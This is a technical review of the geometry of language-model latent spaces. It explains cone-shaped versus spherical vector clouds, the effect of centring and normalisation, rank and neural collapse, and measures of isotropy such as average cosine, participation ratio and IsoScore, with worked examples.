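# Cone-shaped and spherical geometry in the latent spaces of language models

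## Vectors and angles inside a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It represents pieces of text as vectors, which are lists of several hundred to many thousand numbers. These vectors lie in the model's latent space, and each has a length and a direction. In some models, or parts of models, the vectors point every way, like points scattered over a sphere. In others they cluster around one direction and form a narrow cone. The difference matters to engineers, who compare texts by the angles between their vectors, and to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model represents and look for meanings in directions.

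### From token to prediction

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a latent space of 4,096 dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and 768 to 8,192 dimensions.

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". The model looks up the token "France" in its embedding table, which has one row per token. The row for "France" is its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learned in training and that are the same in every sentence.

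The vector then passes through the model's layers, of which Llama 2 7B has 32. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running sum. Each layer adds one vector from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. At layer 5, for instance, h₅ = h₄ + a₅ + m₅, where a₅ is the attention output and m₅ is the feed-forward output. The running total h after any layer is the hidden state of that position. Unlike the embedding, the hidden state depends on context, so "France" has a different hidden state after "The capital of" than after "Anatole".

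The prediction comes from the last position, here "is", because only that position can draw on the whole text. The model takes its final hidden state h, rescales it in a normalisation step, and compares it with a second table, the unembedding table, which again has one row per token. The score of token i is the dot product h·uᵢ, where uᵢ is the token's row: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities:

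p(i) = exp(h·uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(h·uⱼ)

A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. If training went well, "Paris" has the highest score. Ignoring the normalisation, each score is a sum because h is a sum, so we can calculate how much each layer contributed to the score of "Paris".

A language model thus has at least three sets of vectors whose shape can be measured: the embedding table, the unembedding table, and the hidden states at a given layer. The two tables are fixed, but each new text adds more hidden states, and their shape may depend on the choice of texts. A claim that "the model" is cone-shaped means little unless the reader knows which set was measured.

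### Length, angle, mean and covariance

Five quantities are enough to describe such a set, and the vectors a = (4, 3), b = (3, 4) and c = (5, 5) in the plane illustrate all five.

The length of a is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and b has the same length. Their dot product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, here 24/(5×5) = 0.96. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is about 16°. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. Doubling a would double the dot product but not change the cosine. This difference matters because the model computes its scores with dot products, which depend on length, while most studies of shape report cosines.

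The mean vector is the coordinate-by-coordinate average of the set, here (4, 4). Covariance describes the spread around that mean. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 1). The squares of the first coordinates average 2/3, as do those of the second, and the products of the two coordinates average 1/3. These averages are the entries of the covariance matrix Σ. The variance along any vector u of length 1 is uᵀΣu. It is 1 along the rising diagonal and 1/3 perpendicular to it, so the cloud of points is elongated along that diagonal.

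The mean gives the cloud's position relative to the origin, and the covariance describes how the cloud spreads around its mean. Cosines depend on both. The vectors a, b and c all lie within about 16° of one another when measured from the origin, but when measured from their mean, a and b are at a right angle and c is at 135° to both.

### Angles in high dimensions

Sketches on paper are a poor guide to what counts as a large cosine in high dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out the distribution of the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions. The probability density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), so every angle is equally likely in the plane, but angles concentrate more tightly around 90° as d grows.

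The cosine between two independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. For the 384-dimensional embedding space in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 2.9° either side of a right angle. At 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or 0.016, which is less than one degree.

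| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Random pairs with a cosine beyond ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 384 | 0.051 | about 2 in a billion |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | fewer than 1 in 10⁸⁰ |

The last column follows from the density above. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show the same fact geometrically in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Whichever direction is chosen as the north pole of a high-dimensional ball, nearly all of the ball's volume lies in a thin slab around the equator, so almost every vector in the ball is nearly at right angles to that direction.

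A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about half a billion pairs, but even among that many, a large cosine is unlikely to arise by chance. By the extreme-value law that Cai and colleagues derived, the closest pair among 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.09. A cosine of 0.3 between two unrelated tokens would be unremarkable in the plane, but in 4,096 dimensions it is nineteen standard deviations above the mean for random directions and needs an explanation.

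Random directions are also a fair baseline because, as Guha points out, a model's token vectors start out random and therefore nearly orthogonal. In some models they stay nearly orthogonal after training. *LLaCO* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, surveys token vectors in several pretrained models. Average cosines ranged from 0.016 to 0.030, and at least 94.8% of pairs in every model had cosines within ±0.1. Depending on the model, a token had an average of 0.4 to 12 others with a cosine above 0.3. Guha found that many such close pairs are variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

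Even these small averages are not pure chance. The spread of 1/√d applies to a single random pair, and over millions of such pairs the positive and negative cosines would cancel almost completely. An average of 0.016 therefore reflects a slight but real tendency toward positive cosines.

### One table or two

The embedding and unembedding tables each hold one vector per token, and a designer can save memory by using the same table for both. Press and Wolf proposed this technique, called weight tying, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) and found that it improved the predictions of the recurrent networks of the time.

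Tying saves a large share of the parameters in small models and a minor share in big ones. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that, in the Pythia family of open research models, tying would remove 25.8 million of the smallest model's 70.4 million parameters, but less than 5% of the parameters in the 2.8-billion version. Designers have mostly tied the tables in small models but not in large ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and keep them separate from 8 billion upward. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 tie, while DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 do not.

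When the embedding and unembedding tables are separate, they differ considerably. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's embedding with its unembedding and found an average cosine of 0.012, about what unrelated directions would give. Early in training, the embeddings still had nearly uniform lengths, close to their starting values, while the unembeddings had grown longer for more frequent tokens, up to a point.

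The same researchers compared the untied OLMo-1B with a tied one, which uses a single table for both embeddings and unembeddings. Separate training runs generally produce different coordinates, so the researchers first fitted the linear map that best aligned one table with the other. After this alignment, the tied table had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's unembeddings and 0.53 with its embeddings. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which slightly weakens the comparison, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering (0.64 against 0.51), and Press and Wolf had seen the same tendency in 2016. Measurements of a tied model's "embeddings" therefore describe something closer to an unembedding table, which explains part of the disagreement over which models are cone-shaped.

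### Features as directions

So far the directions have had no meaning attached to them. Interpretability researchers call a property of the input that a model represents a feature, and their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a feature corresponds to a direction in latent space. On this view a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

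where each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and most of the f's are zero for any given text.

In the best-known example, from 2024, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the hidden states' component along that direction, the model began writing about the bridge.

The angles between feature directions affect how accurately a feature can be read out. Suppose every direction v has length 1. If v₁ is at a right angle to all the others, the dot product h·v₁ equals f₁ exactly. If v₂ has a cosine of 0.3 with v₁, the dot product also includes 0.3 times f₂, which is interference. Models appear to store far more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions can't all be at right angles, and the practical question is how close they come.

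The hypothesis has a lot of support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. It also shows how much the results depend on choosing the right feature. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readouts instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A successful readout is not enough to show that the model uses the direction. To show that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see the output change, as in the bridge example.

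The hypothesis that a feature is a direction does not hold for all features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. A circle spans a plane, so a single direction cannot represent it. By intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use them to solve problems that involve counting forward through days or months. This exception is fairly mild, because a plane is still flat and different planes can still be nearly at right angles to each other. Researchers have also found no linear representation for relations that rarely appear in the training data, such as which person runs which company, although they did find one for countries and their capitals. The hypothesis is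 therefore a good first approximation that needs checking case by case.

The set of vectors one measures and the feature directions that make them up can each have their own geometry. Guha found open models, most of them small and with tied tables, in which the average cosine between token embeddings is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, far higher than chance would produce. It is less clear whether this means that such models waste most of their space and have little room left for features. Do the vectors in a language model use all the directions available to them, and where they do not, does it matter for the features?

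## What a cone is and what a sphere is

A cloud of vectors forms a cone when all its vectors have a large component in common. We can write each vector as a sum,

h = μ + e

where the shared component μ is the same for the whole cloud and the remainder e differs from vector to vector. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, describe hidden states with this model. The shared component is the cloud's mean vector, and its direction is the axis of the cone. Suppose for now that every remainder has the same length r and points in a random direction. The shape of the cone then depends only on how r compares with ‖μ‖, the length of μ.

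### The angle between two vectors in a cone

The dot product of two vectors from the cloud has four terms:

h₁·h₂ = ‖μ‖² + μ·e₁ + μ·e₂ + e₁·e₂

In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly at right angles to one another and to any fixed direction, so the last three terms are small. For the same reason, the squared length of each vector is close to ‖μ‖² + r². Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

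cos(h₁, h₂) ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + r²)

The cosine between a single vector and the axis is the square root of this, ‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + r²).

If ‖μ‖ = 10 and the remainders have length r = 10, the cosine between two vectors is 100/200 = 0.5, so they are 60° apart and each is 45° from the axis. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine varies little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the remainders are shortened to r = 1, the cosine rises to 100/101 ≈ 0.99, so the vectors are about 8° apart and each is about 6° from the axis.

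The remainders of the two vectors are at right angles, which places the vectors a quarter-turn from each other around the axis. If each vector is 45° from the axis, they are therefore 60° apart, rather than the 90° they would be on opposite sides of it. The remainders are also nearly at right angles to μ, so all the vectors make almost the same angle with the axis, and the cone is hollow. *Accumulated Random Distances in High Dimensions* (2020) explains that a slice of a sphere parallel to its equator is itself a sphere with one dimension fewer. On an ordinary globe, the slice is a circle of latitude. In 4,096 dimensions, the vectors of a cone lie near a slice that has nearly as many directions as the full sphere.

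Real models have values of ‖μ‖ and r in the range of these examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports both values for OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2, measured after averaging each token's hidden states over many contexts. The last three columns of the table follow from the formula. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

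| Cloud | ‖μ‖ | r | Cosine of a pair | Angle between a pair | Angle to the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide example | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 60° | 45° |
| Narrow example | 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 8° | 6° |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.63 | 51° | 37° |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 379 | 115 | 0.92 | 24° | 17° |
| Gemma-2, layer 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 0.10 | 84° | 72° |
| Gemma-2, layer 26 | 424 | 281 | 0.70 | 46° | 33° |

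Even the narrow example is realistic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that, at the layers where each model's languages overlapped most, the average cosine between random pairs of vectors was 0.86 in the small multilingual model BLOOM-560M and up to 0.99 in other models.

Averaging makes a cone narrower. If we average n independent vectors from a cloud, the shared component stays the same, but the remainders partly cancel, leaving a remainder of length r/√n. Averages of 100 vectors from the wide example have remainders of length 1, as in the narrow example. The table's values for GPT-2 and Gemma-2 come from averages, so individual hidden states have longer remainders and lower cosines than those listed.

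This effect distorts a common way of comparing texts, which is to average each text's hidden states and take the cosine of the averages. Longer texts appear more similar whatever their content. Mitra and Kumar showed this with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 10 and r = 64. By the formula, the expected cosine is only 0.02 between single vectors but 0.71 between averages of 100. They also compared solutions to 164 programming problems in four code models. Earlier work had concluded that such models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way, but differences in token count alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in how close those languages appeared to Python.

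### What centring recovers

Centring subtracts μ from every vector, leaving only its remainder e. In the narrow example, this lowers the average cosine from 0.99 to about 0 and makes the cloud spherical. The difference between any two vectors stays the same, because μ cancels in h₁ − h₂ = e₁ − e₂. Before centring, the shared component uses one direction and leaves the other 4,095 available. A high average cosine is therefore poor evidence that a model is wasting its space.

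An offset does compress the angles. In *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (2026), a paper on searching large collections of embeddings, the angle θ between two remainders determines the angle between the full vectors:

sin(θ_full/2) = √(1 − c) · sin(θ/2)

where c is the average cosine of the cloud. In the narrow example, two unrelated vectors with remainders at 90° are 8.1° apart, and two related vectors with remainders at 60° are 5.7° apart. Their cosines are 0.990 and 0.995, where centring would give 0 and 0.5. The related pair still has the higher cosine. In this model an exact search by dot product returns the same ranking however narrow the cone is, though a reader who treats 0.99 as a sign of similar meaning will go wrong.

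These results assume that the remainders point in random directions, but we can't check this from the average cosine. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs (counting each vector's pairing with itself) is the squared length of the mean vector, whatever the remainders look like. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) analyses hidden states from a 32-layer language model for 169 combinations of demographic attributes, such as age and political party. The length of the mean vector was 0.950 times the average length of the vectors, which implies an average cosine of about 0.950² = 0.90. The median cosine at layer 17 was also 0.90. Determining whether the cloud would be spherical after centring required examining the remainders themselves.

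### Three meanings of "sphere"

Writers on language models use "sphere" for three different things, and a cloud can fit one description without fitting the others.

The first is a set of vectors of equal length, which all lie on the surface of a sphere around the origin. The vectors can point in any direction. Those in the narrow example form a cone and also lie on a sphere, because they all have a length of about 10.05.

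In the second meaning, the directions spread evenly around the origin, and the lengths may differ. This report uses "spherical" in this sense, as the contrast to "cone". A weaker condition is a mean of zero and equal variance along every direction. The four vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) satisfy it, with a variance of 1/2 along any line through the origin, although they point in only four directions. In high dimensions, vectors with evenly spread directions often have nearly equal lengths too. Bandeira and colleagues explain that the lengths of random high-dimensional vectors concentrate around one value. If each of 4,096 coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the length is about 64, give or take 0.7.

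The third meaning comes from the design of the models. Before an attention or feed-forward sublayer reads a hidden state, most current models normalise a copy of it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 and the Pythia models use LayerNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ √d · (h − m**1**) / ‖h − m**1**‖ + β

Here m is the average of h's coordinates, **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gains γ and the bias β in training. Both formulas leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

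For example, the hidden state h = (1, 1, 3, 5) has d = 4 and length 6. With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm multiplies it by 2/6 and gives (0.33, 0.33, 1, 1.67), which has length √4 = 2. LayerNorm first subtracts the coordinate average of 2.5, which leaves (−1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 2.5), and then rescales this to (−0.90, −0.90, 0.30, 1.51), also with length 2. Both methods give length 2 for any input of four numbers, except all zeros for RMSNorm and four equal numbers for LayerNorm. Doubling h would not change either output. The sublayer therefore receives the direction of the hidden state without its length.

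The gains γᵢ start at 1, so at the beginning of training the outputs lie on a sphere of radius √d. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outputs stay on a sphere only if all the gains keep the same absolute value. Otherwise the gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose half-widths under RMSNorm are √d·|γᵢ|. Under LayerNorm, the ellipsoid also has one dimension fewer than the space, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) adds that the bias β moves the whole ellipsoid. Since β is the same for every token, it can be part of a shared component.

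The running total h does not lie on this sphere. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models. The hidden states grew longer from layer to layer, and their lengths varied widely. Normalisation reduced this variation by a factor of 10 to 100, but only in the copies passed to the sublayers.

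Normalisation does not remove a cone either. RMSNorm without its gains leaves every vector's direction unchanged, so two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 still have a cosine of 0.99 afterwards. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Centring instead subtracts μ, the average of the whole cloud, so the two would coincide only if μ pointed along (1, 1, …, 1). Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states have almost no component in that direction on average, even in models that use RMSNorm, which does not remove it. LayerNorm's subtraction therefore has little effect on trained models. The gains can narrow or widen a cone, for instance by shrinking an outlier dimension, a single coordinate with very large values.

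On the normalised surface, a cone is a cap around the axis, like the Arctic on a globe, and its vectors lie near the edge. (With unequal gains, the cap is part of an ellipsoid.) "Cone versus sphere" thus means part of the surface versus all of it. In 4,096 dimensions, a cap that extends 45° from its centre covers less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the sphere. But surface area is a bad measure of how many distinguishable vectors a cap can hold. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the number of points that fit on a sphere with all their pairwise cosines inside a fixed band grows exponentially with the dimension, even for a band of high cosines such as a cone would produce.

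### Shapes that people confuse with a cone

The word "cone" has another use in interpretability. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses a concept cone for truth to capture what one direction alone might miss. The cone is the set of all sums λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … in which no λ is negative and each v is a direction that makes a language model treat statements as true. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, use the same construction for a whole dictionary of concepts in vision models. A concept cone is a set of directions that a researcher picks out, and it doesn't describe where the cloud of hidden states lies. It need not be narrow. The directions v in the truth cone are at right angles to one another, so any two of them enclose a quarter of a plane. A perfectly spherical cloud could contain many concept cones, and they are not a defect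 that centring needs to correct.

**Uneven variance** is more like a cone, and many papers call both "anisotropy". A cloud with uneven variance may be centred on the origin but stretched, like a cigar. If half the vectors are near (10, 0) and the other half near (−10, 0), their mean is about zero, and the cosines between them are close to either 1 or −1. These cosines average about 0, as they would for vectors spread evenly over a sphere, even though the vectors lie almost entirely along one line.

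Centring doesn't change a cloud's shape, and an average cosine near zero after centring is no evidence that the cloud is spherical. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) gives a short proof. The K centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the sum of the K squared lengths plus all the dot products between different vectors. If the centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between different vectors must therefore be exactly −1/(K − 1), or about −0.001 for 1,000 vectors, whatever the cloud's shape. Abrahao withdrew some earlier results that had relied on such averages. The spread of the cosines, or the variance along each direction, is more informative.

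Real clouds often have both an offset and uneven variance. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, the three directions with the most variance after centring held 31%, 20% and 12% of the total. If the 169 vectors had been evenly spread, each direction would have held about 0.6%. The two problems need separate fixes. *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes a 2018 method that subtracts the mean vector and then deletes the few directions with the highest variance, which also discards any features in those directions. Rescaling every direction to the same variance would even out the cloud without discarding anything, as long as no variance is zero.

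The rank of a set of vectors is the number of dimensions they span. **Rank collapse** happens when the vectors of different tokens fall into a few dimensions or become identical. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved that this happens in a network made only of attention layers. Each attention output is a weighted average of vectors from the text. Averaging makes the vectors more alike, which makes the weights more alike, so the next layer averages more thoroughly. The proof splits the vectors into a shared part and a remainder, as in the cone model, and shows that the bound on the remainder is roughly cubed at every layer. Leaving constants aside, a remainder of 0.1 would shrink to 0.001 and then to 10⁻⁹. Rank collapse is the limit of a cone as r goes to zero. At that limit, centring leaves only zeros, and no later operation can restore the differences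 between the tokens.

Ordinary language models avoid full rank collapse mainly because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. In a simulation with 32 tokens and six layers, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) found that the rank stayed at 32 with this addition and fell to 1 without it. The addition doesn't rule out a partial collapse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports groups of tokens in GPT-2 Medium with mutual cosines of 1 and interprets them as a partial rank collapse. This evidence is ambiguous, because a cone whose μ is 100 times as long as r has a cosine of 0.9999 and can still have full rank. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) gives stronger evidence of collapse in T-JEPA, a text model that learns to predict vectors instead of words. After training became unstable at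 step 9,340, the average cosine approached 1 and the effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the vectors use, also fell.

**Neural collapse** merges vectors that lead to the same output. Researchers first described it in image classifiers trained far beyond the point where they stopped making errors. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists its four properties. All final hidden states of one class shrink to a single point, the class mean. The class means, after centring, have equal lengths and are as far apart as possible. The output vector for each class lines up with its class mean. Finally, the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. In a language model the class is the next token, so "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" would have identical final hidden states if "Paris" followed both.

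Neural collapse produces a different kind of shape from a cone. Its definition applies to class means after centring, so a cloud can show neural collapse with or without an offset. Centring removes the offset but can't separate two texts that the model has mapped to the same point. Losing this distinction doesn't harm the prediction, since both texts lead to the same word, but it would matter to a researcher who hoped to read the subject of the text from the final hidden state.

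Language models do not meet the conditions for complete neural collapse. The equal-angle arrangement allows at most d + 1 classes in d dimensions, and vocabularies are much larger. Tokens also differ greatly in frequency, and the same text can continue in several ways. In the collection of children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, over half the texts begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of those. Their small models still moved partway toward collapse. With larger models and longer training, the class means spread more evenly over a sphere, but they did not line up more closely with the output vectors.

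In larger models, most of the variation within classes remains. Abrahao took the hidden states just before the final layer in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and grouped them by next token. Between 79 and 91% of the variance was between contexts that led to the same token in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it was 69%. Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context. The supporting proof, which covers categories of two tokens, shows that the more the context reveals about which of the two comes next, the more the hidden states must differ.

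Complete collapse does occur in artificial languages. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small models on 800 inputs with eight possible labels, such as "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar vectors. With enough capacity and training time, these similarities disappeared, and the vectors for the eight labels ended up about equally far apart. By contrast, in the Pythia models, which were trained on real text, Abrahao found that the share of variance between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7% by mid-training, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

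## How concentration and isotropy are measured

A cloud of vectors can be offset from the origin, have uneven variance, or both, so describing it takes at least two numbers. Many papers report only one and call it "isotropy". Trott and Rivière (2026) point out in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* that the field has no agreed measure. Of the nine measures in common use, three depend on the mean, four on the covariance, and two on both.

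### Measures of the mean

The usual measure is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. Scale each of n vectors to length 1, and let R be the length of the mean of these unit vectors. The average over all n² pairs is then R², but n of those pairs match a vector with itself and have a cosine of 1. Leaving them out gives

average cosine = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

The average cosine similarity of a set of vectors can be computed exactly without sampling pairs. If n vectors are scaled to length 1 and R is the length of their mean, the average cosine over all distinct pairs is (nR² − 1)/(n − 1). R is 1 if all directions coincide and 0 if they balance out, so the average cosine ranges from 1 down to −1/(n − 1). With n = 1,000 and R = 0.7, it is 0.49, almost the same as R². Finding R takes only a single sum over the vectors.

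Most studies estimate the average cosine from a sample of vector pairs. In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) used 250,000 pairs and found much lower average cosines than earlier studies that had used as few as 1,000. They suspected that sampling noise caused the difference, but noise can explain only a small gap. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03.

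A second measure divides the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors:

‖mean of h‖ / mean of ‖h‖

This ratio runs from 0 to 1. If all vectors have the same length, the ratio equals R, and its square is close to the average cosine. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, computed the ratio and the average cosine for every layer of three code models. In CodeLlama, the lowest ratio was 0.85, whose square is 0.72, and the lowest average cosine was 0.74.

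When vector lengths vary widely, the squared ratio of the mean vector's length to the average length can differ greatly from the average cosine. Suppose 99 vectors of length 1 and one of length 1,000 point in random directions. The mean vector has a length of about 10 and the average length is about 11, so the ratio is about 0.91, as in a narrow cone, even though the average cosine is about 0. A large gap between the squared ratio and the average cosine is therefore a sign that a few long vectors dominate the mean.

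The length of the mean vector, ‖μ‖, is informative only when divided by r. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether ‖μ‖ correlates with the average cosine across the layers of many models, and found no significant relation in GPT-2 or in some speech and vision models. This is weak evidence against a shared component, because hidden states can grow longer from layer to layer, while the average cosine depends only on the ratio ‖μ‖/r.

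Statisticians have a third measure, the concentration κ of the von Mises–Fisher distribution. This distribution plays the role on a sphere that the bell curve plays on a line. Its density at a unit vector u is proportional to exp(κ m·u), where m is the axis. A κ of 0 means that all directions are equally likely, and there is no upper limit. Sra (2016), in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning*, gives an accurate estimate for high dimensions:

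κ ≈ R(d − R²) / (1 − R²)

The same R gives very different values of κ depending on the number of dimensions. For R = 0.5, κ is 1.8 in three dimensions and about 2,730 in 4,096 dimensions. Comparing κ therefore makes sense only between clouds of the same dimension. In that case, R would give a similar result, as *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) notes.

Small samples also inflate the estimate of κ. A sample of 1,000 random directions has an R of about 0.03 by chance, which in 4,096 dimensions gives an estimate of 130 where the true value is 0. *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* (2026) proves that κ² has an unbiased estimator but κ does not, so no correction removes this error entirely. The average cosine avoids the problem, since its expected value for random directions is 0 at any sample size. The distribution is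 more useful for modelling a cloud of several cones, each with its own axis and κ.

### Measures of the covariance

Rotating a centred cloud of vectors onto its principal axes removes all correlations between its coordinates. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The standard measures of spread use only these d numbers, so they don't depend on the cloud's offset from the origin.

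The simplest measure is the share of variance along the top principal component, λ₁/Σλ. It ranges from 1/d, when the variance is equal in all d directions, to 1, when all the points lie on a straight line. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, used the share of the original coordinate with the largest variance instead. Across 19 text encoders, this share correlated at 0.95 with how much other similarity measures outperformed cosine. This variant doesn't require finding the principal axes, but rotating the space changes its value. Parupudi classed an encoder as anisotropic if one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, but this cutoff is hard to transfer between encoders of different sizes because 1% is about 4 times an even share in 384 dimensions and 41 times in 4,096.

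The participation ratio uses all the variances:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many dimensions a cloud of points spreads across. It ranges from 1 to d, and it equals k when k variances are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes PR as a soft version of the rank. Adding a tiny variance in a new direction raises the rank by 1 but hardly changes PR.

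Effective rank counts dimensions in another way. It turns the variances into shares pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank also runs from 1 to d, but small variances affect it more than they affect PR. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calculates it from the variances, as above. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the singular values of the table of activations, which for a centred cloud are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The results can differ greatly. For a centred cloud in 100 dimensions with a variance of 1,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the others, the effective rank is 2.0 from the variances and 57 from the singular values. The singular-value formula also does not centre the activations, so a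 shared component adds another large singular value.

### IsoScore step by step

Rudman and colleagues designed IsoScore to give 1 for a round cloud of points and 0 for a line. A cloud in the plane with variances of 3 and 1 along its principal axes scores 0.6.

1. Rotate the cloud onto its principal axes and list the variances: λ = (3, 1).
2. Rescale the list to length √d: λ̂ = √d · λ/‖λ‖ = (1.34, 0.45).
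3. Take its distance from the list (1, 1, …, 1) that a round cloud would give, and divide by the largest possible distance: δ = ‖λ̂ − **1**‖ / √(2(d − √d)) = 0.60.
4. Convert this to a number of dimensions: k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d = 1.6.
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1) = 0.6.

Most of these steps cancel. The two lists in step 3 both have length √d, so the squared distance between them is 2d − 2Σλ̂. By step 2, Σλ̂ = √d · Σλ/‖λ‖, which is √(d·PR). It follows that δ²(d − √d) = d − √(d·PR), and step 4 becomes k = (√(d·PR))²/d = PR. Therefore

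IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (d − 1)

The worked examples in *IsoScore* agree with this. For a sampled cloud with variances of 3 and 1, the paper reports a k of 1.61, and the participation ratio is 1.60. For one with variances of 75 and 1, both values are 1.03.

Rudman and colleagues tested IsoScore and four other measures against six requirements. One, for example, was that moving or rotating the point cloud should not change the score. Only IsoScore met all six. The participation ratio was not tested, but it would have met them too, apart from its scale. The average cosine met only one, invariance under rotation. This result follows from the choice of requirements, which define isotropy as evenness of variance, whereas the average cosine measures the mean.

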